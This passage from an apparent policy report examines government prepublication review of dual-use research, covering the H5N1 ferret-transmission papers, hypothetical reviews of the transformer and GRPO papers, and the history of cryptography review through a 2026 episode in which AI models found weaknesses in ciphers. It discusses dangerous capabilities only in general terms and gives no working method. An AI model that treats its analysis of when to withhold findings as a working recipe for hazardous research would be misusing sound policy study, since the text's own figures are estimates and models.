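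| Remove details | The finding is useful without the recipe, and the recipe is hard to reconstruct | A warning that a model's safeguards come off easily, without the data that removes them |
| Share with approved readers | A known group needs everything, and some authority can choose the readers and keep the material secret | The full questions and answers from a test of what a model knows about pathogens |
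| Forbid | Severe harm could follow soon and cheaply, no defence exists, and rediscovery is slow | A tested recipe for making a common model give working pathogen instructions |

Most capabilities papers fit the first row. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) support some restrictions on AI capabilities. They expect limits on access to algorithmic insights to be "blunt" but sometimes justified, and would consider secrecy orders on patents only for extreme cases.

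Removing details can seem an attractive compromise between publishing a paper and withholding it. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) ranks what researchers can release, from least to most: the bare idea, pseudocode, a detailed paper, source code, and a finished product. The less they release, the more skill a reader needs to reproduce the work. But even the bare idea may point a capable reader in the right direction, a danger that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an "idea hazard".

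Shevlane and Dafoe explain who benefits from each kind of published material. Code mostly helps less capable users, because experts can rebuild it from the paper. Weights help people who can't afford to train the model. A strong scientific insight helps highly capable groups that had not quite reached it themselves. An agency that removes the code and leaves the explanation therefore slows down amateurs but barely affects a rival lab.

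Cutting material from the most important AI papers may not be useful. The main lesson of the Chinchilla paper fits in one sentence: as computing power grows, training data should grow in step with model size. Without that sentence, the paper would have no point. The transformer paper states its central idea in its title, *Attention Is All You Need*. Cuts work better when the valuable part is the result of a long search, such as the exact mixture of training data or a set of carefully tuned numbers, because a reader who knows that a good answer exists still has to find it.

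### Two papers on bird flu

In 2011 NSABB had to choose between these options for two papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus rarely infected people and did not pass easily between them, but by May 2012 it had killed 357 of the 604 people whose infections the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had paid several groups to find out which genetic changes might let the virus spread easily from person to person.

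Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam modified the H5N1 virus and passed it from one ferret to another until it could travel through the air between cages. Five genetic changes were enough. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin-Madison combined a modified part of H5N1 with the virus behind the 2009 flu pandemic. This hybrid also spread between ferrets, but it killed none of them, and existing vaccines and drugs worked against it. Gottron and Shea (2012) note in *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* that both groups submitted their papers abroad. Fouchier's went to the American journal Science and Kawaoka's to the British journal Nature.

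Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before NSABB had seen either paper. White House security staff were worried when they read the manuscripts, and the health department asked the board for advice. Ehrlich (2014), who served on the board, recalls in *H5N1* that members spent hundreds of hours on the question, all in private. On 20 December the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The vote was unanimous, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*.

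The recommendation had no legal force, and it depended on a secure system for giving public health researchers the missing details, which the board wanted the government to set up. The editors of both journals waited to hear how this would work before deciding whether to cut the papers, according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*. One of the experiments had taken place in the Netherlands and one of the journals was international, and *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* reports that no authority was "able and willing" to decide who deserved access.

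Under an international agreement, countries share flu virus samples and, in return, the benefits of research on them. In February 2012 a WHO meeting recommended publishing both papers in full, partly because countries that supplied samples might stop if others kept the results from them.

When the board met again on 29 and 30 March, it had revised manuscripts, new information about the virus in the wild, and a classified security briefing. Officials said they had still not found a way to restrict access. Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* reports that this left members to choose between full publication and none. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications.

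NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) describes the members' disagreement over Fouchier's paper. The majority thought the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The minority thought they did, and that the paper would help someone misuse the research in the near term. The majority expected the data to help health officials watch for dangerous strains, but the minority replied that existing surveillance was too poor to use the data, and that looking for these mutations might distract officials from others.

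Nature published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and Science published Fouchier's on 22 June, about eight months after the board began its first review. Nature had commissioned its own assessment of the risks and benefits, and its editors announced that they would not consider cutting key details from future papers or limiting them to selected readers.

### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier also needed an export licence. European Union rules require one to send certain civilian technology with military uses outside the EU, and their list includes dangerous H5 bird flu viruses. In April 2012 the Dutch government decided that sending the manuscript to Science counted as an export. Enemark calls this the first time any European government had applied the rules to a scientific manuscript. Exporting without a licence could have brought Fouchier up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. According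 to a presentation published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2021), Dutch officials saw the licence as the only instrument they had. Fouchier applied under protest and got his licence on 27 April.

Erasmus Medical Center then challenged the requirement, citing the EU rules' exemptions for "basic scientific research" and information in the public domain, which resemble those in American export rules. On 20 September 2013 a court in Haarlem rejected both arguments. The judges found that the methods went beyond public knowledge, and took Science's willingness to publish them as a sign that they were new. They also held that the research wasn't basic because making the virus airborne was a practical goal, and that researchers can't decide for themselves whether their work is basic.

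By the same reasoning, AI researchers would have little protection in the EU if governments added training methods to the list. Journals and conferences want new results, so almost any publishable paper would count as outside the public domain. Most capabilities research also has a practical goal, such as a higher score or a cheaper training run.

But in mid-2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling without deciding whether the rules applied to the paper. The judges held that Fouchier had suffered no damage and no longer had a legal interest in the case, because he had asked for a licence and received it. After more than three years, Dutch scientists still didn't know whether they needed a licence to publish such work.

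### How well the board decided

The board did some things well. It asked sensible questions, listened to the authors and changed its recommendation when it learned more. For example, Fouchier clarified that his airborne virus killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into the nose or windpipe.

It's less clear that the new facts explain the reversal. Ken Berns, a member of the board, says in *One Study, Two Paths* that "they couldn't make redaction work" because no agency would take on distributing the details. If so, some members may have voted to publish a paper that they would still have preferred to redact. Michael Osterholm, a member who had opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that officials had slanted the meeting towards publication and that the classified briefing was useless. An NIH official answered that many members had found the briefing "thorough and helpful",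 according to CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*. Outsiders can't tell who was right, since the briefing is secret.

The timing made the decision harder. Ehrlich argues that the NIH should have noticed the danger when it funded the experiments, years before the papers were ready to print. As the funder, the NIH also had an interest in the outcome, and the head of the institute that paid for the work took part in the board's meeting as a non-voting member. The board had made a hurried decision before. In 2005 it recommended publishing work on the 1918 flu virus, and its chairman, Paul Keim, later wished that it had had more time, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*.

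The 12–6 vote should worry the designers of an AI review most. Eighteen experts read the same manuscript and could question its authors, yet they disagreed about what the virus did to ferrets, which researchers can test. Reviewers of AI research would have to predict what thousands of other people will do with a method over several years, and they would have 14 days to do it under the design that seems most likely to survive in court.

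### Whether a reviewer would have stopped the transformer

If the agency had existed in June 2017, it would have received *Attention Is All You Need*, a paper on machine translation by eight researchers, most of them at Google. The best translation systems of the time mostly read a sentence one word at a time, which made training slow. The paper proposed a model that instead relied on attention, which let it weigh every word against all the others at once.

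The 20% rule would easily have caught the paper. The smaller of its two main models scored 27.3 on a standard test of English-to-German translation and took $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ operations to train. The best earlier single model in the paper's comparison scored 26.0 and took $2.0 \times 10^{19}$ operations, about six times as many.

A reviewer of "Attention Is All You Need" in 2017 would have seen that attention was several years old and that the new part was using it without recurrence or convolution. Anyone with eight graphics chips could train the smaller model in 12 hours, but the obvious use was better translation, which few people would call dangerous. Others seemed likely to find the same method soon, because Facebook researchers had posted a fast translation system a month earlier that also avoided reading word by word. Withholding the paper would have hurt everyone who worked on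 translation.

The paper's one hint of wider importance was a plan to try the method on images, audio and video. A very perceptive reviewer might have inferred that it would work for almost anything, but plenty of papers end with similar hopes. A reviewer worried about misuse would have cleared the paper at once. One who wanted to slow AI progress might have held it because of its sixfold saving, but would then have had to hold the Facebook paper and many others for similar reasons. Clearance seems by far the most likely outcome, though it isn't certain.

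### Whether a reviewer would have stopped GRPO

In February 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek posted *DeepSeekMath*, a paper on a small language model for mathematics. It introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same question, and each answer gets a reward $r_i$. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to how it compares with the rest of its group:

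$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

PPO, the usual method at the time, trained a second network, often as large as the model itself, to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves a lot of memory.

A reviewer would probably have been more interested in the paper's data collection than in its reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had collected 120 billion tokens of mathematical text from the web. After training on this text, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 36.2% on a test of competition problems, ahead of a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning later raised the score of the version trained to follow instructions from 46.8% to 51.7%, a useful but modest gain.

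The paper also gave a reassuring explanation of that gain. With GRPO, the model gave the right answer more consistently but was no more likely to find it at least once in many attempts, so the paper concluded that the training had probably not improved the model's fundamental abilities. The previous October, another group had published a method called ReMax that also did without the second network.

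A reviewer who wanted to cut something from DeepSeekMath would probably have removed the recipe for collecting the data and left in GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Eleven months later, DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1. An American agency couldn't have held back the paper in any case, because a Chinese company wrote it.

Supporters of review could avoid relying on such judgements by proposing that every paper above the threshold be held for a few months. This would have delayed the transformer, though probably not GRPO, because the paper that introduced it didn't report how much training computation it saved. It would also delay every other large improvement, including those that nobody has reason to fear.

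### Appeals, reasons and expiry dates

Authors need a way to challenge a hold before the delay harms them. Ehrlich proposes an independent commission for the life sciences, and leaves open whether a dissatisfied agency could appeal to a cabinet member or the National Security Council. Neither would be much use to a graduate student whose paper on an optimiser has been held. A small technical panel uninvolved in the original decision could hear an appeal within about ten days, in addition to the court review that the Constitution probably requires.

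The panel should also be able to rule on whether the authors had to submit the paper, even after the agency has cleared it. Otherwise authors could end up like Fouchier, who lost his chance to challenge the rule because he got a licence. Many qualified AI reviewers work for frontier labs, so the panel would have to exclude anyone whose employer gains from a hold. Ehrlich wants similar limits on agencies that funded the research under review.

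The agency should tell authors which of the reviewer's questions decided the case and what the answer was. If it held a paper because it expected rediscovery to take nine months, the authors could respond by pointing to a group in Zurich that has nearly found the same method. Giving them reasons reveals little, since they already know the method. The agency could also compare its estimates with how long rediscovery actually took, which hardly anyone has measured. After a few years of records, it could stop holding the kinds of papers whose results others always rediscover within weeks.

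Those estimates could also set the expiry date. Suppose that keeping the method from outsiders who don't have it is worth $B$ a month, and that the hold costs authors and other researchers $c$ a month. With a mean rediscovery time of $m$ months, the chance that outsiders still lack the method after $t$ months is $e^{-t/m}$. The hold is worth keeping as long as $Be^{-t/m}$ is greater than $c$, so it should end after

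$$t^* = m \ln\left(\frac{B}{c}\right)$$

months. If $m = 6$ and the benefit is twice the cost, that is about four months. If the benefit is four times the cost, it is about eight. Doubling the estimated harm adds only four months, while doubling the rediscovery time doubles the hold. If $B$ is smaller than $c$, the agency shouldn't hold the paper at all.

The expiry date matters most when the agency never hears about a rediscovery, for example because a rival lab finds the method and keeps it secret. Without a date, the authors could still be waiting for permission to publish a method that all their competitors already use.

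## How government review of cryptography research has worked, 1977 to 2026

The closest thing to a trial of prepublication review for AI research has been in cryptography, the study of making and breaking codes. Since the 1970s, researchers in universities and companies have produced mathematical results that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wanted to control. The NSA both deciphers foreign messages and protects American ones, so a strong new cipher can make the first job harder and the second easier. The dispute has gone on long enough to show how quickly other researchers independently rediscovered several results, which hardly anyone has measured in AI.

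### A letter and two secrecy orders

Governments once did most of the serious work on codes, in secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two people who had never met to agree on a secret key, even if someone was listening. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT invented RSA, which lets anyone encrypt a message with a key the recipient has made public.

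In 1977 the IEEE, an engineering society, scheduled a symposium that included several papers on cryptography. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) recounts that a member, Joseph Meyer, wrote to warn the society that presenting the papers might expose it and the speakers to prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act. Meyer worked for the NSA but gave only his home address. Admiral Bobby Inman, then the agency's director, denied that it had tried to suppress academic work, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had written on his own initiative.

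The Stanford group consulted the university's lawyers and went ahead, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Hellman himself presented the papers of his graduate students, including Ralph Merkle, so that the university would stand behind them if anyone got into trouble. The government took no action.

Hellman had tried to avoid this conflict by asking NSA staff which research areas to stay out of. They wouldn't tell him, presumably because the answer would have revealed which ciphers worried them.

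The government then turned to secrecy orders on patent applications. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received one for an encryption device. The Patent Office gave no reason, didn't say how long the order would last and didn't mention an appeal. Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle received another for an inexpensive voice scrambler they planned to sell. After widely reported protests, the government withdrew Davida's order in June and lifted the restriction on the scrambler in October.

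The NSA's own staff had disagreed about whether the scrambler should be secret. *Newly unclassified NSA document on cryptography in the 1970s* (2021) quotes an internal history, according to which neither the research directorate nor the one that protects American communications thought it should be. Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, argued that so many similar systems were already public that it was "too late to try to close the door". Any reviewer should ask, as he did, whether an invention adds much to public knowledge, and he seems to have been right that this one didn't. But the operations directorate wanted secrecy, and the order was issued.

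In *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard*, an unclassified summary of a study on another dispute, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence urged Congress to clarify the government's role in public cryptography. Congress never created a general duty to submit cryptography papers for review.

### Sixty days for the National Science Foundation

The NSA also tried to influence research before it began. In 1977 an official at the National Science Foundation agreed to let the NSA comment on grant proposals in cryptography, but insisted that it give reasons for any objection. In the summer of 1980 Inman wrote to the foundation about proposals from Adleman and Rivest. The NSA thought publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that the researchers contact it directly about support.

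The foundation funded both Adleman and Rivest. Adleman's award letter, which Wallerstein quotes, required him to report any result that might need classification and to delay publishing it while officials decided. If they took more than 60 days, he could publish. MIT objected that this wording was unnecessary for Rivest's grant, because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. The two sides negotiated different wording, and Rivest got his grant in September 1981.

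An AI funder could copy this clause fairly easily. It sets a deadline, makes publication the default, and lets officials stop a paper only by classifying it. But the author has to notice that a result might be dangerous. Adleman knew which of his results could break a cipher, while "Attention Is All You Need" gave its eight authors little reason to see a security problem.

### Forty-six papers

In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to find a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They rejected compulsory review of all cryptography papers, partly because none of them had asked for a security clearance, so they couldn't judge how much secrecy the country needed. They also expected researchers to cooperate more willingly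 with a voluntary scheme.

Under an arrangement proposed in 1981, authors could send a manuscript to the NSA at the same time as to a journal. The agency would return it promptly and explain any changes it wanted, as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could turn to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Even after the committee's review, neither the author nor the journal had to comply.

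Davida, the only member to dissent, argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. He also worried that a voluntary scheme might lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found security problems in two, just over 4%. Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with the outcome of both cases, but doesn't say what the authors changed, if anything. Researchers published fewer than 100 cryptography papers a year at the time, so the agency probably saw at least a quarter of them, which is decent participation for a scheme with no penalties.

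The scheme had no visible effect on 44 of the 46 papers, which critics can cite as evidence that it was unnecessary and supporters as evidence that it was harmless. This is weaker evidence about dangerous papers, because an author who expected an objection could choose not to submit. NSA officials feared that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, would be published without review in this way. They also disliked reviewing manuscripts that journals were already circulating.

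Wallerstein also lists features of cryptography that made review manageable. The field had a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew each other. The NSA used cryptography every day and could judge the papers itself. Problem papers were rare. An agency reviewing AI research would receive more than 400 times as many papers a year from arXiv's machine learning section alone as the whole field of cryptography produced then. It would also have no comparable experience of training frontier models.

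### Merkle's second paper

By 1989 Merkle had designed two ciphers, Khufu and Khafre, that ran quickly in software, while working at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Xerox sent his paper to the NSA before publication. The agency asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox, which had large government contracts, agreed.

But an outside reviewer already had a copy of the paper and gave it to John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy campaigner, who posted it on an internet discussion group that July. Merkle presented the work at a leading cryptography conference the following year. In 1991 the academics Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack on Khafre, which they could do only because its design was public.

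A company with government contracts had complied with an informal request to withhold a paper, as a frontier lab might today, but the hold failed because one reader disagreed with it. Many AI papers have more than ten authors, and colleagues often read drafts before submission. A law with criminal penalties would deter some of these people from leaking a paper, but it would have to deter all of them. Even in 1989, the NSA had no way to remove a text from an online discussion group.

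### How long secret discoveries lasted

Secrecy has sometimes lasted much longer when a discovery stayed inside a government agency or a cooperative company. Researchers at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, invented the main methods of public-key cryptography before academics did, and GCHQ admitted this only in 1997. IBM discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, while designing the US Data Encryption Standard. The NSA already knew the technique and asked IBM to keep it secret.

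| Discovery | First found in secret | First published by others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption of the RSA type | Clifford Cocks, GCHQ, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | 4 years |
| Diffie–Hellman key agreement | Malcolm Williamson, GCHQ, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | 16 years |

These gaps are much longer than the rediscovery times of 3 to 12 months in the earlier model of delay. The typical gap may be even longer, since nobody outside the agencies knows about secret discoveries that no one has found again. IBM's silence is the best example for supporters of review. The company strengthened the new standard against the attack without explaining why, so the public got a safer cipher while other countries went without the technique.

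But only a few dozen people outside government were looking for such results in the 1970s, and they worked with pencils and slow computers. Thousands of people now work on training methods, with help from AI models. The GCHQ cases suggest that rediscovery can take years in a small field, but they don't justify assuming the same for AI.

### Encryption exports, until 2000

The government had more power over encryption products than over papers, because it had classed cryptography as a munition since 1954. In the early 1990s, companies could generally export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has $2^{40}$ possible values, about a trillion. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, found the key protecting a message from Netscape's export browser in eight days, using spare time on other people's computers.

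Strong encryption spread despite the export rules. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon turned up abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case. Printed books were exempt from the rules, so in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned a printed copy of the source code for a later version and rebuilt the program.

The Clinton administration also tried to preserve government access to encrypted messages. In 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, which offered strong encryption but gave the government a copy of each chip's key. Matt Blaze of AT&T found a way for users to keep the encryption and disable the government's access, and the administration gave up on the chip in 1996. That same year, it moved most commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions rules to the Commerce Department. In January 2000, while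 Bernstein's and Junger's lawsuits were still in court, it lifted most remaining export limits on retail and open-source products.

*NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) describes how the NSA, beginning in the mid-1990s, went from delaying civilian encryption to helping companies use it. In the 2000s, however, the agency promoted an algorithm that it could break.

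The export limits probably kept weak encryption in common use for several more years, which helped the NSA read foreign traffic. They also did lasting damage. In 2015 researchers discovered that many websites still accepted the short keys of the 1990s, and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them. The mathematics stayed public throughout, in journals and textbooks that foreign programmers could read.

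### Weaknesses that AI models found

The dispute returned in 2026 because of AI. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that each lab, while testing unreleased models, had discovered weaknesses in cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. These are flaws in the mathematics behind the methods, and they don't affect the "post-quantum" standards, newer ciphers designed to resist quantum computers. The labs saw no immediate threat to the public.

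The labs had told the government first. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that private talks had been going on since the summer, with Google taking part to a lesser extent. The labs had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared China might steal the work.

On 2 December the NSA publicly urged operators of national security systems to switch to post-quantum cryptography immediately. In the passages quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), it cited discoveries by frontier companies but didn't describe them. After a briefing, Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common method, was affected. Officials said there was no immediate threat, according to *NSA urges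 faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

In this form of redaction, the public learned that the weaknesses exist and roughly where to look, but not the method. Anthropic and OpenAI also withheld the exact dates of their discoveries and consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when. The warning probably sped up the switch to safer ciphers, since Google and Mozilla brought their plans forward, but every capable mathematician also learned from it that there was something to find. The price of Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves, fell sharply.

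### Who paused, and when

Published accounts of the pause differ. The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. At that point, neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied the report (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Three days later, VandeHei wrote that the administration had asked the labs to pause, but that it was unclear whether all of them had.

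Reuters was more definite the same day, citing two anonymous sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused work at the NSA's request (carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). According to the report, Google's work had nearly stopped in November, and one source said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. Constantin (*NSA AI cryptography curbs*, 2026) points out that nobody had reported Google's pause before.

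The joint statement of 5 December does not announce a pause. The labs write in the present tense that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, and defend this as good practice. Both accounts could be accurate if the labs have stopped trying to develop attacks but still measure what new models can do. Outsiders can't check whether this is so, which is a disadvantage of restricting research by private request.

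### The rules the NSA was considering

Reuters also described what might follow the pause. The NSA was considering three rules and had shown them to the companies:

- people in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work
- companies would have to limit how far commercial users can use AI to find weaknesses in ciphers
- the NSA would get a first look at any significant findings in AI-assisted code-breaking

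Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements, how the government would impose them, which agency would police them, how widely they would apply, or how anyone would enforce the need for clearances. The Commerce Department, which has traditionally controlled cryptography exports, did not immediately comment.

Giving the NSA a first look is the rule closest to prepublication review. If the agency only gets a copy and a few days' notice, the rule resembles MIT's practice in 1980 of sending it papers. A rule that makes the lab wait for permission is a prior restraint and would need a much better justification in court.

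The clearance rule could lead to prepublication review even if the rule doesn't mention it. People who gain access to the most sensitive intelligence normally sign an agreement like Frank Snepp's to submit related writings for approval. A lab researcher who signed one to keep working would have consented to review, which the university group in the earlier examples never did. Researchers could still argue that consent means little if they would otherwise have to leave their field.

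Clearances would also divide the labs' staff, because the government normally grants them only to US citizens. One of Reuters' sources said officials might classify the work of some foreign cryptographers, who would then be unable to read it. The labs would have to seek exemptions or give the research to Americans. Commerce's export controls in June also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, but those controls ended within weeks, while a classified result can stay secret for decades.

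This may be part of a wider practice. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares the practice to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of how the government handled the encryption problem.

### Whether a pause helps

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the government's role on a 6 December podcast. He called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and who sees the results. But he described encryption as something of a special case because of the government's strong interest in it, so his remarks give little support to a review of AI research in general.

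Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, expects the NSA's plan to fail because foreign companies will do the research that Americans can't. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that large technology companies and other independent experts also think controls would harm national security.

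Soghoian is right about the long run, but GCHQ kept its monopoly on RSA-type encryption for four years. For the NSA's purposes, a secret only has to last until people have replaced the weak ciphers. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, up to 6.8 months after their statement. In the earlier model of delay, with a mean rediscovery time of $m$ months, the chance that nobody else has found the weaknesses by then is

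$$e^{-6.8/m}$$

With a mean of 48 months, the length of the gap before RSA, the chance is 87%. It falls to 32% with a mean of six months and 10% with a mean of three. The shorter means seem more realistic because two labs separately found weaknesses in the same period, although the labs don't say whether they found the same ones. Most of the internet will also take longer to switch than two companies with advance warning.

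A pause lets rivals catch up if they keep working. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had already lost nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the lead. The NSA can reply that the lead matters less if China steals the results. A ban on further discoveries leaves less to steal, but better security at the labs would also reduce the risk of theft while letting the work continue.

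Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, argued in Fortune on 4 December for disclosing such findings carefully without slowing the research. She wrote that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. The joint statement cites her article to support its point that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from finding the same things. She and the NSA could agree to withhold a working attack for a while, but they disagree about whether Americans should keep looking for more.

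Goldwasser's side has a strong argument, because cryptographers come to trust a cipher by trying to break it and failing. In 2022 two researchers in Belgium broke SIKE, a serious candidate for the post-quantum standards, in about an hour on an ordinary processor. They published the attack, which ended SIKE's candidacy before many people depended on it. If the labs can't attack the new standards with their best models, the world may adopt one with a flaw that someone else finds first. The limits on commercial users could do similar harm, because a model can't easily distinguish a cryptographer testing a standard from a spy.

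Soghoian also doubts that the NSA should be in charge. He told Reuters that one never knows whether "the sword or the shield" is making the agency's decisions (Wheatley, 2026, *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*). An agency that gets the first look at a broken cipher can warn the public or quietly use it to read other people's messages. In this case the NSA issued a warning within months, but Nicolai's scrambler and the algorithm of the 2000s are reasons not to rely on a warning every time. VandeHei thinks no other federal agency has the skills and staff for the work, so Congress might have to let the NSA do the analysis and have someone else decide on publication.

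### Applying this to a training method

Cryptography makes several of a reviewer's questions easier to answer. A new attack threatens particular ciphers, and an expert can try it on a short key and calculate how much more computation longer keys would take. The people who need protection can switch to another cipher, and the hold on publication can end once they have. Switching limits the harm, though it doesn't protect messages that spies have already recorded.

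The university group's training method has none of these features. Any harm depends on what someone later builds with it, and defenders have nothing to patch, so publication does not become safe after a particular date. The agency could only wait for others to rediscover the method.

Supporters of broader review can point out that general-purpose models found the weaknesses. On this view, controls on cryptography research act late, because the important step was the training that made the models good at mathematics. This is a fair account of where the danger came from. But to prevent it, a reviewer reading a 2024 paper on reinforcement learning for theorem proving would have had to predict that the method's successors would find flaws in RSA or elliptic curves two years later, and then hold back everything else the method was good for.

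The 1981 arrangement would suit a small class of AI papers much better, such as those on new ways for models to find a particular type of software flaw. The harm from such a paper is specific, experts can test its claims, and companies can install a patch. Few people work on each technique, so reviewers could know most of them by name. Authors might well submit voluntarily, as a good share of cryptographers did, if they trusted the agency to get the flaws fixed.

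## Measuring the cost to universities and open science

Researchers who don't trust a reviewing agency may avoid work they would have to submit to it. Suppose a doctoral student in the university group has an idea for a cheaper training method, reads the review law and decides to work on tumour detection instead. Her research would have been legal, and the agency might have cleared the paper in a day, but the agency's records will contain no submission, hold or complaint. When people avoid lawful work for fear of a rule, it is called a chilling effect.

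### Counting delays and finding missing work

The direct burdens of review are delay and paperwork. An agency can measure both from its own records and by asking a sample of authors how long the forms took. If authors spend two hours on the form for each of 100,000 papers a year, the forms take up the working time of 111 people, nearly four times the number of reviewers in the base case. The 4,975 papers wrongly flagged in that case would wait a combined 191 years if each review took the full 14 days.

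Direct costs can lead to other costs. *Opportunity Cost Case Studies* (2018), which examines US rules on dangerous pathogens, separates direct costs from their indirect effects and from the later consequences for biodefence. A chilling effect can also arise without a direct cost, as it did for the student in the example, who never filled in a form.

Researchers usually estimate missing work by comparing people whom a rule affects (the treated group, $T$) with similar people whom it doesn't (the control group, $C$). If $Y$ is the average number of papers per person, the estimated effect is

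$$(Y_{T,\text{after}} - Y_{T,\text{before}}) - (Y_{C,\text{after}} - Y_{C,\text{before}})$$

For an AI review, one could compare authors in the listed subjects with authors in other subjects, before and after the law. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. The estimate would be too high if researchers moved from the listed subjects to the others, because the comparison group would grow as the listed group shrank. Following individual researchers, starting a few years before the law took effect, would therefore be better.

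Surveys are quicker, but people with a grievance are more likely to answer, and many who say they will leave a field never do.

### Patents kept secret in the Second World War

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies the closest historical case, the American patent secrecy programme of 1940 to 1945. The Patent Office issued more than 11,000 secrecy orders, on about one in 25 applications, for inventions as different as radar and synthetic rubber. Inventors under an order could not disclose the invention, obtain the patent or appeal. The government lifted nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945.

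Gross measured how firms' patenting changed after the war depending on what share of their wartime applications the government had made secret. Relative to their pre-war records, firms that had all their applications in a field made secret were 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in 1946–50 than firms that had almost none made secret. The gap was still 25 points in 1956–60, more than a decade after the secrecy orders ended.

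Small firms reacted most. Among those with fewer than 20 patents before the war, the gap was 67 points in 1946–50 and 40 points a decade later. For larger firms it was about 20 points, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Firms with government research contracts showed no clear effect either. Patent records can't show whether firms stopped inventing or only stopped patenting, but Gross thinks the pattern suggests that firms did less research, because large firms would have found it easier than small ones to switch to trade secrets.

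The secrecy orders also held back inventions that would have built on the secret ones. An order on an application from 1940 delayed the patent by about two and a half years, while one from 1945 added almost no delay. Among firms without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940. The difference came mainly from citations in patents filed three or four years later, and then faded, so Gross concludes that a generation of follow-up inventions was never made but that the ideas were not permanently forgotten.

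Supporters of review can cite two findings from this study. Secrecy seems to have worked, because new technical terms from the secret patents spread through other patents and books only after the orders ended. Gross also found no loss of later citations for patents that officials had examined and cleared. The second finding is less reassuring for AI research, because the Patent Office wrote to applicants when it imposed an order, and those whose inventions it cleared may never have known about the examination. AI researchers would know, because they would have to submit their papers for review themselves.

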